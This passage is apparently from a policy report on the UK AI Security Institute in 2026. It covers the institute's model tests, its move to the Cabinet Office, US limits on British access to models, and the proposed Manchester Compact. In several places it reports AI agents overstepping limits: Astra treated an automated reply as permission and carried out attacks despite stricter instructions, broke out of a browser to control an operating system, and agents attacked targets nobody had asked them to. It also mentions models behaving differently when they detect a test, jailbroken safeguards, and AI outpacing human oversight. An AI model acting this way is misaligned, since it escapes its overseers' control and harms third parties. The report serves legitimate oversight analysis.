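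Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after reasoning that no person had written it. A human employee given that reply might also think the decision was theirs, so this part of the evidence is ambiguous, but the attacks that came after the stricter instructions are harder to excuse.

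The institute thought the test's main weakness was that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result. A model that treats the scenario as unreal might act more recklessly than usual, while one that treats it as an assessment might act more carefully. The comparison between models is slightly more reliable than the 29.2 per cent figure, provided the models were about equally good at detecting the simulation.

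### Did the findings change anything?

The July incident had its clearest effect on the institute. On 1 October the AI Security Institute published an update on the security changes it had made to its tests, and the runs on Zero Energy took place without internet access. Later that month it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic also planned to study the transcripts, though this was not itself a new safeguard.

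Among government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre gave the response most clearly linked to the institute's tests. After the Zero Energy results, it told organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, Engadget reported. Peter Haigh, a senior technology official there, said only the urgency of the advice was new. The test therefore changed official public advice within days, although no company had to follow it.

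The institute wrote in its open-weight comparison that the jumps in ability it measured in April also prompted international warnings about cyber risk. How much its tests contributed is hard to judge, because Anthropic had already given governments reason to act by announcing that Mythos Preview was dangerous and starting a project to protect important software.

The institute's tests have probably improved developers' safeguards, but the effect is difficult to verify. Beaumont counted dozens of weaknesses found in biological safeguards. In the Trends Report, the institute linked the improvement in these safeguards to extra layers of protection and to greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks, some of which it found itself. But because the report does not name the models, outsiders cannot match a particular discovery to a repair, or check that a company made one.

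No published finding is known to have stopped or delayed a release. The institute tested Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, but the public did not see the results on supply-chain attacks until 25 days later. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework, and said it had strengthened its protections. It attributed the rating to its own investigation, in which Astra broke out of a web browser and took control of a well-protected operating system. The institute may have influenced the protections privately, but OpenAI could also have learned from the attack on Hugging Face.

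Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the model, to warn that not observing failures did not prove Astra was reliable in every setting. The warning is consistent with what the institute had seen, although OpenAI did not credit the institute in its note on the change.

The institute's research on persuasion, emotional dependence, self-replication and the narrowing gap between open and closed models has had no known effect on a model release or on British policy, though some of it may have been useful in private briefings. The government's stated aim for the Trends Report was modest. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as a summary to "cut through hype and misinformation", which it could do without changing what any minister or company does.

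## The move to the Cabinet Office and the dispute over American models, July to October 2026

On 22 July 2026, the government published plans to move the institute to another department, six days before the institute discovered what its agents had done on the live internet. Andy Burnham had just become prime minister and abolished DSIT, which had housed the institute since 2023. By late September his government faced a more urgent problem, because the White House had reportedly asked American developers to keep their newest models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them.

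### How Burnham divided DSIT

Most of DSIT's work went to two other departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet on the reorganisation, the business department took over science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The culture department took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK. A day earlier it was still unclear which department would get that service, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

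The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption moved there too. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, supported by his own adviser, inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

This left some awkward overlaps. The Cabinet Office now leads on getting civil servants to use AI, while the digital service that modernises their systems is in the culture department. The business magazine Raconteur reported that DBIST and the Cabinet Office would share oversight of the £500 million sovereign AI fund. Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, holds his post jointly in those two departments and attends cabinet, so he can at least settle disputes between them.

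### The case for the change and the objections

The government argued that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy" and so do not need a separate department. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said the change would bring technology closer to industrial policy. This is a reasonable argument for putting science and business together, but it has little to do with the institute, which does not support an industry. A better argument for moving the institute, which the Cabinet Office did not make in its fact sheet, is that an urgent warning about a model should reach the prime minister sooner from his own department.

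The Institute for Government has estimated that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up and far more in lost productivity. It also found that later governments broke up earlier super-ministries, partly because the larger industries crowded out the smaller ones. That worry applies more to science inside DBIST than to the AI Security Institute.

Matt Clifford called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Liz Kendall, the outgoing technology secretary, had warned in January that Britain had two years to secure a foothold in AI. Rough industry estimates put the disruption at six months, a quarter of that time.

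Ian Hogarth, who became the institute's chair at its launch, warned that random reorganisations make civil servants leave. This objection matters most for the institute, because its researchers can easily find better-paid work. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving had left his post as chief scientist by October, but he may have left for reasons other than the reorganisation. Hogarth and Clifford had both helped to build the arrangements that Burnham was changing, so they knew well how these worked but also had a reason to defend them.

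### Testing and promotion in one department

The institute had always shared a department with the people promoting AI, so this conflict of interest existed before the move. But the Cabinet Office is responsible for spreading the use of AI within the state. If the institute finds a serious fault in a model that civil servants already use, the finding could embarrass its own department as well as the company that made the model.

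The fact sheet gives some idea of the government's priorities. The Cabinet Office mentioned the institute only once, in a list of responsibilities it was taking on to "deliver this step change" in civil servants' use of AI. It described the AI Taskforce's purposes as growth, prosperity and public sector transformation, with no reference to risk.

Sharing a department could also be useful. Officials who want to connect an AI agent to tax or benefit records could ask the institute how such agents behave when they get stuck, which it had just learned from a bad experience of its own. Whether they would listen depends on how free the institute is to give unwelcome answers. An Act of Parliament could have given it a right to publish its findings, whichever minister it answered to, though an Act might not have prevented the move to the Cabinet Office, since public bodies with statutory powers also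 change departments.

MPs were already finding the institute hard to question. In a letter dated 7 September, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. The reorganisation and the July incident may explain some of the delay, but the letter came in the same week that newspapers reported that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model.

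### What Washington had restricted in June

The Trump administration mocked worries about AI safety in 2025, but in spring 2026 it began testing models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 2 June an executive order asked developers to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

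Ten days later the administration went much further and issued an export control directive covering two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was more dangerous if misused, and Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the ban also covered foreign employees of American companies.

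| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Closed to anyone who was not an American national | Closed to anyone who was not an American national |
| 13 June | Anthropic suspended access for all users | Anthropic suspended access for all users |
| 26 June | Open to approved American companies and agencies, including their foreign staff | Still restricted |
| 30 June to 1 July | Controls lifted, with Anthropic and the government planning wider access | Controls lifted, then open to the public worldwide |

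Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, authorised the partial return in a letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the letter exempted the approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from needing an export licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls altogether four days later, but he had shown that Washington could cut off every foreign user of a model within a day.

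The June ban kept the institute from Mythos 5 only briefly, if at all. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, according to Westminster Brief. By late July it was running Mythos 5 in the tests that went wrong.

By then, nobody outside the administration seems to have known what the rules were. In the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, senators asked for a clear account, within 30 days, of the policy on limiting access. Britain's main source of information about frontier AI depended on that policy. The administration also refused to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

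### Mythos 5.1 and the request from the White House

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the American government to widen access in the US and abroad "as quickly as possible" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not explain publicly who had decided on the restriction.

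About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that the institute had not received the model before its launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this had never happened with a major model before. This is hard to reconcile with the complaints of 2024, when most leading laboratories had reportedly given the institute nothing before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the more cautious claim that it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The *Financial Times* also reported that unnamed British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

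De Zoete confirmed the gap in a letter to Byrne that month, writing that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, and de Zoete cited this as evidence that the institute's relationships still worked. Mint, an Indian newspaper, quotes him as saying that these relationships let the institute test "a range of models" representing jumps in capability across the industry.

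It was still unclear why the institute had not been allowed to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that Mythos 5 had also been limited to American organisations for a time, yet the institute had been allowed to test it.

On 24 September Politico offered a possible explanation, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. The two companies had launched several models two days before the report, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Politico's sources were one person familiar with the matter and one senior American official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The next day an unnamed British official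 confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. Neither company confirmed it, and the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with both companies and with Washington.

The American official said the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy probably required an American review first but did not ban British testing, because the institute had seen Astra before its release only weeks earlier. The effect on the institute would then depend on how long the American review took. If the review ended just before launch, the institute would still be allowed to test the model but would have no time to do so.

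There is a fair argument for some delay. A model that finds security holes quickly is dangerous to share until defenders have repaired the worst of them, and each extra organisation that holds it gives spies another target. American officials could also have cited the institute's own July incident as a reason to doubt British precautions. But Chatham House had argued in July that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he was right about that, the United States was delaying help it could use.

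### How much access Britain got back

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. Butcher, summarising the report, described the administration as "ordering" companies to stop sharing models, whereas Politico had described a request. Butcher also wrote that access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind was returning.

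In a public speech the next day, Narayan announced security measures and confirmed that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express. He did not name all the models, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost wider access.

Argon was a weak test of whether the dispute was over, because Google makes it and Politico had reported a request only to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), Google was giving Argon to selected cybersecurity partners and taking part in the American government's voluntary review when it announced the model on 30 September. Narayan's statement shows that the institute could test at least one leading American model before its general release, but not that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1.

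The length of the interruption is equally uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. But the request may have come before the first report, and the reversal before the second. Anthropic had in any case withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, almost six weeks before Narayan spoke.

The government could have cleared up much of this. Narayan had told MPs in a written answer in January that the government does not give a running commentary on which models the institute tests. Yet ministers or officials had named Mythos, Fable, Astra and Argon when they had access to announce. Staying silent only about failures to get access makes it hard for Parliament to judge whether voluntary access works, and the government's main reason for not legislating was that it does.

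### What Britain can offer or withhold

The institute has influenced the companies most by being useful to them. One of its researchers told The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that developers try to fix the problems it finds and then report back. The institute also says Anthropic and OpenAI have given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Companies have good reason to want this help, but they also have to stay on good terms with a government that can stop them selling abroad.

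The UK government is also a customer of these companies. Its memorandum with Anthropic covers both adoption and safety research, and the Cabinet Office now oversees both the institute and the use of AI across the public sector. The government could refuse to buy any model that the institute had not tested. This may be the strongest argument for keeping testing and adoption together, though ministers would have to accept slower adoption for a threat to do so to be believable. The government is also only one of the companies' many customers.

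Google DeepMind's presence in London gives Britain some influence over one frontier developer, because British law applies to its offices and staff there. But an American company owns it, and Britain has no similar influence over a model that Anthropic builds in California. Britain is also not close to having its own substitute for American models. The minister who spoke in the Lords in June cited £1.6 billion for "sovereign AI capabilities", made up of the £500 million fund and £1.1 billion for AI hardware. That money could support useful British firms without producing a rival to Mythos.

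Diplomacy seems to have worked in October, if the *Telegraph* was right about Narayan's lobbying. Other countries had tried it too. Three Japanese banks got access to Mythos after the American treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. But disputes over other issues can disrupt access that depends on diplomacy. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might see American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its rules on online speech. He did not speak for the administration, although Washington had already let disputes over online safety and tax hold up the 2025 technology deal.

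Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He wrote that any British AI strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that need American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The return of access in October is only weak evidence against the bleakest version of this forecast. Narayan himself warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

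### Would a British law have secured access?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights over AI, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Such a law might have helped in September, depending on whether the company wanted to sell the model in Britain and whether the US government was making a request or giving an order.

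If Parliament had required companies to submit frontier models to the institute before offering them to British customers, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to refuse the White House's request, or at least to ask for a quick review. Otherwise it would have had to keep a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 out of Britain or break British law. Anthropic might have launched the model in Britain a few weeks late, but the institute would have tested it before British customers got it.

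The same law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain. Parliament could require any developer with British customers to submit all its models, including those it sells only in the United States. This would be much harder to enforce, and would confirm the suspicion that Britain was trying to govern American technology from abroad.

If Washington had issued another export control order instead of a request, an American company would almost certainly have obeyed it. Britain could have fined the company for complying, but defying the order would still have been illegal in the United States. Only the American government could then have restored access, whatever law Parliament had passed.

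The European Union's experience suggests that a law alone does not secure access to a model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that in April, European authorities had almost no insight into Mythos while the British institute was already testing it. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after negotiations over the terms and the American export controls. It did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

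The comparison is imperfect, however, because the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August. Those powers also belong to the Commission itself, not to ENISA, which was negotiating for access. Britain's goodwill approach got faster results in the spring of 2026, but the episode does not show how a company would respond to a formal demand from the Commission.

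When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". That principle has little bearing on testing before release, when nobody is using the product yet. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Within weeks, the dispute over access made her question more pressing.

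American legislation might do more than a British Act to secure British access to American models. The senators who wrote in August wanted a statute setting out a public, durable framework for evaluating frontier models. Such a law could allow trusted foreign institutes to test models alongside American agencies. The senators were mainly concerned with American companies and their customers, so Britain would have to argue to be included.

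### A role that depends less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has "much to offer beyond pre-deployment testing". They first propose that it support Britain's AI assurance industry. The institute could help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in places such as power networks, and the UK Accreditation Service, which approves testing and certification bodies, could then certify the firms that met them. Government buyers would have a list of qualified suppliers, and the certificate might help those firms win private work too.

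They also want the institute's Inspect software to become the industry's standard tool, which would lower costs for new firms. The government has estimated that Britain's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, up from a little over £1 billion when the government last measured it. A forecast of nearly twentyfold growth deserves some suspicion. A better reason for the proposal is that an assurance firm can examine an AI system as its customer uses it, without needing permission to see an unreleased model.

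Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this role would take the institute beyond its present remit as a security research body. Ministers would have to widen that remit. The role would also move the institute closer to promoting an industry. Staff who had helped firms become trusted suppliers might later find it awkward to report that the firms' checks were poor. Leaving certification to the accreditation service reduces this problem, provided the institute stays free to criticise the certified firms.

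The second proposal is for research on subjects that industry has neglected. One is verification, or how to check whether a developer or a country is doing what it claims with its AI. Another is how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, which might have helped the people whom the institute's own agents contacted in July. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute choose one or two such subjects and work on them with ARIA. They think the institute could act as an honest broker because neither the United States nor China created it.

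Verification would be most valuable if governments agreed limits on AI, because someone would have to check compliance. Without an agreement, the institute might spend years on methods that nobody was obliged to use. But negotiators are less likely to accept limits that nobody can check, so waiting for a treaty before starting the research would also be a mistake.

Helping other countries is closer to what the institute already does for similar bodies abroad. A shared method would let a small country test the models its public services buy, and might give the institutes more influence if they asked for access together. The method would not replace that access, because most of the other institutes have an even weaker claim to American models than Britain does. A larger British-led network could also increase the suspicion in Washington that McBride described.

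The institute can also test open-weight models without asking a company or the White House, as it did with Chinese models in July. The best of these were only months behind closed models in cyber skills, so such tests give a delayed but independent view of what models can do.

All of this would take staff time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that running fewer tests before release would free some of it, but they warn against overstretching the technical staff. They advise the institute not to become a research funder or to lead the spread of AI in public services. The institute has already run a £27 million grant programme, and it now belongs to the department in charge of that spread. Recruitment would also suffer, because some researchers who accept the institute's lower pay to study unreleased models would be less willing to accept it to write requirements for assurance firms.

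## The warning to the Prime Minister and the proposed Manchester Compact, September to December 2026

On 22 September 2026, Andy Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would seek common global rules for AI. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to hold back new models from British testers. By 30 November, the agreement Burnham wanted had a name, the Manchester Compact, and the institute's directors had written to warn him that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it.

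### The offer at the United Nations

Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. Burnham promised to use it to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He wanted the standards to give governments enough transparency and access to prepare for the risks.

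The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported more of the speech in *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" in a divided world and argued that elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed principles that each country then applied at home.

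That is a useful precedent for how to negotiate, but in 2008 the large economies already had bank regulators with the legal powers to enforce what the working groups agreed. Britain has no such regulator for frontier AI developers.

According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Donald Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails before Burnham's speech, posting in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham also used the speech to announce a partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. The partnership gives little reason to expect American support for the standards, because the two governments can defend power stations together without agreeing on rules for developers.

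### Measures at home

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, set out the domestic side of the policy on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the task to protecting children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's early laws had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors. He concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison is less favourable to his policy than he intended, because the Act of 1833 gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills, whereas developers can still refuse the AI Security Institute access.

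The most practical measure that day was to use frontier AI in the government's own cyber defences. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots had already helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, and ministers planned to extend the pilots. They also expected the work to support wider adoption of AI in the public sector. Here the government's two aims fit together, because officials can fix weaknesses using the same AI capabilities that help attackers find them.

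Ministers were much more tentative about the law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed, sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the bill's main changes would be to extend the rules to data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computer systems, require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, and raise fines.

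In October the Cabinet Office undertook only to "explore" adding protection against AI, including the risk of systems that evade human oversight. It would also look at how to identify and report near misses. A near miss might be an AI agent that gets into a hospital's network but is stopped before it does any damage. Such reports could reveal a pattern before somebody gets hurt. But if only the organisations that run services had to report, a hospital might not know whose agent it was or why it acted. The developer is more likely to have the records. When Downing Street described the bill again on 30 November, it did not mention a duty to report AI incidents.

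The government did promise an amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether its own services should come under the new rules, which it was asking private water companies to meet.

The Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This is separate from the sovereign AI fund of the same size. When 10 Downing Street announced the money, it did not say how much the institute would receive or how many years it would cover. A tenth of the sum would equal about three-quarters of the institute's annual funding, but protecting thousands of schools and hospitals could easily use most of the money.

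| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | Still undecided or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before Parliament, not yet law | Final text |
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | Under consideration | Who would have to report, and under what law |
| Security rules for government services | Amendment promised, requiring only a review | Whether the rules will apply to departments |
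| Extra £500 million | Funded in the Budget | The institute's share |
| More AI in government cyber defence | Announced after two pilots | Size of the programme |
| Plan for incidents involving AI agents | Officials at work on it | What the government would do in an emergency |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Announced on 30 November | Its members |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December | Its contents |

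Burnham will chair the AI Cabinet Committee, which Downing Street gave the job of unlocking the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". A committee under the prime minister can settle arguments between departments quickly, which may help after the division of DSIT, but it cannot force companies to do anything.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In the last week of November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attackers had used AI tools. His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI and that investigations were continuing. IBTimes UK reported that nobody had established who was responsible.

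AI's role in the attack was therefore inferred, although the people who inferred it had presumably seen evidence that the public had not. Speed alone proves little, because criminals have used ordinary software to automate attacks for decades. Better evidence would be an agent's instructions left on a DWP machine, or a developer's record of an account that had carried out the same steps. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have such a record.

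Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown. The number may have risen partly because victims had begun to look for signs of AI, though the institute's tests of cyber skills also gave reason to expect an increase.

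The centre had warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That week, Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", as reported in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

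### What the institute told Burnham

Burnham was speaking to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons select committees and questions the prime minister on any subject. He brought a letter dated the day before, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had signed it, and the institute published it that afternoon at his request.

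Burnham read the committee their main conclusion, that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, with potentially significant harm. He was less guarded in places. He told the MPs, "We're at the tipping point", and his office left the words about uncertainty out of its press release. But he also said that the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist.

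The directors were worried about AI systems that build other AI systems. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains how this works now. Agents write and run code, repair the systems that researchers use, and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. As models improve, they can do more of this research, which in turn produces better models. The institute reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which the process needs no human.

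The directors wrote that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Much of the evidence for this comes from the developers. According to a summary by the business site Inc. Russia, Anthropic's models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of its research tasks in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

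These are large changes, even if the exact figures are unreliable. The companies made the measurements themselves, as the institute acknowledged, and six days of agent work may be worth much less than six days of a good researcher's time. OpenAI also valued its researchers' use of agents in September at about twice their pay, excluding shares. It based this on the prices it charges customers, so the figure is a better measure of how heavily the researchers use agents than of how much they gain from them. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

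**Faster progress from 2027.** The institute thought that automated research could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027. It also gave reasons why this forecast might fail: a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. If agents did nine-tenths of the work ten times faster and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the whole project would go only about five times faster, though that would still leave regulators very little time. Even infinitely fast agents could not make the project more than ten times faster.

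The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes them as saying that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend.

The first part of this has the best published support of anything in the letter. By late 2025 the institute had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, and in 2026 it published cases of agents attacking targets they had not been asked to attack. The government had sounded more positive about similar evidence a year earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards.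 Both descriptions are fair, because resistance to jailbreaks had improved a lot from a low base. But jailbreak tests provide little evidence about whether a more capable model would stay under control when left to do research. The directors were pointing to an absence of evidence on that question, which is a good reason for caution but does not show that the techniques will fail.

The institute argued that partial automation could also be dangerous. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and the errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. No published experiment shows this happening across generations of models at a frontier company. The argument is still persuasive, because a researcher who directs six days of work in one day cannot read all of it.

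Companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments could then learn about a new ability long after the company has begun to use it. Outsiders can hardly verify how common this is, which is part of the institute's complaint. Internal use also exposes a limit of the testing Britain has built since 2023. Testing a model shortly before release protects customers well, but it comes too late if the danger arises while the model is helping to build its successor.

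### Four guardrails and a summit

Burnham asked other countries to agree on a principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
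- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, where governments can discuss them. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and Burnham hopes to have the Manchester Compact agreed at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. If models' cyber skills kept improving at the rate the institute measured in February, the length of the tasks they could complete would grow almost sixfold between his evidence and the summit.

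The standards may therefore matter sooner than the compact. According to Inc. Russia, the institute planned voluntary standards on how companies monitor their most advanced models, what they disclose about automated research, and how they manage risk. Each developer still sets its own limit on risk, but a common standard would at least let a government compare companies' answers to the same questions.

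Writing standards is also a new role for the institute. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had already described it in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. Companies may speak to the institute less freely once its findings could become rules.

### What a compact could bind

A G20 agreement is a political promise, and the group has no court to enforce it and no inspectors to send to AI companies. If the compact worked as Burnham hopes, each member would write the guardrails into national law, and its own regulator would enforce them.

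Britain has not done this itself. The second guardrail would need developers to have a duty to report incidents, and the third would need outside experts to have a right of access. A Commons committee had proposed both 12 days before Burnham spoke, and the government had introduced neither. Burnham can reasonably reply that a rule shared by 20 members is worth more than a British one, and that a country about to negotiate may not want to fix its position too early. But other governments are likely to ask why they should legislate first.

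The guardrails also differ a great deal in how easily anybody could check them.

| Guardrail | What an inspector could check | What would remain hard to know |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Whether the company monitors its agents and can shut them down | Whether a more capable model would behave the same way |
| Openness about risks | Whether reports arrive on time and match the company's records | Incidents that the company failed to notice or record |
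| Independent checks | Whether experts got the access they asked for | Whether the company has other models it did not mention |
| A force for good | Whether the company blocks particular kinds of misuse | Whether AI does more good than harm overall |

The second and third guardrails could become enforceable rules fairly quickly. The first is the most important and the most difficult. The institute had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as intended, so a government that took the wording literally would have to prohibit every frontier model. Negotiators will probably settle for things a company can demonstrate, such as how much of its agents' work it monitors and how fast it can stop them. The fourth is an aspiration, and spending much of a short negotiation on it would be a mistake.

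Checking a whole country would be harder than checking a company, because inspectors would need to know whether a large training run was taking place at an undisclosed site. In October the Cabinet Office described verification as an emerging field in which Britain could lead, and promised details of its support in the coming months. Cavanaugh and Camilleri later recommended verification to the institute as a research subject. In Washington, lawmakers were considering closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad for export control. A record of where the chips are could also show where a secret training run would be possible.

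### Why Washington might refuse

As the Associated Press noted in its report of Burnham's evidence, Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national and economic security priority. He therefore has little reason to open American laboratories to foreign experts unless he is confident that Chinese laboratories will open too. His administration had also just shown, in the dispute over early access, that it wanted to see new models before its closest allies did.

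The G20's recent history is not encouraging. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, proposed a global compact on AI that would include effective human oversight and a strict ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Mohan (2025), in *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*, reported that the United States boycotted the summit and that Argentina left the negotiations just before envoys from the other members adopted the declaration. The White House accused South Africa, the host, of weaponising its presidency.

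Burnham could similarly get a text without American agreement. Such a text might still influence what most of the world does on climate change or minerals, but on frontier AI it would leave out the country where most of the leading companies are based. The remaining members could set conditions for selling models in their markets, which are large in total, but those conditions would not apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

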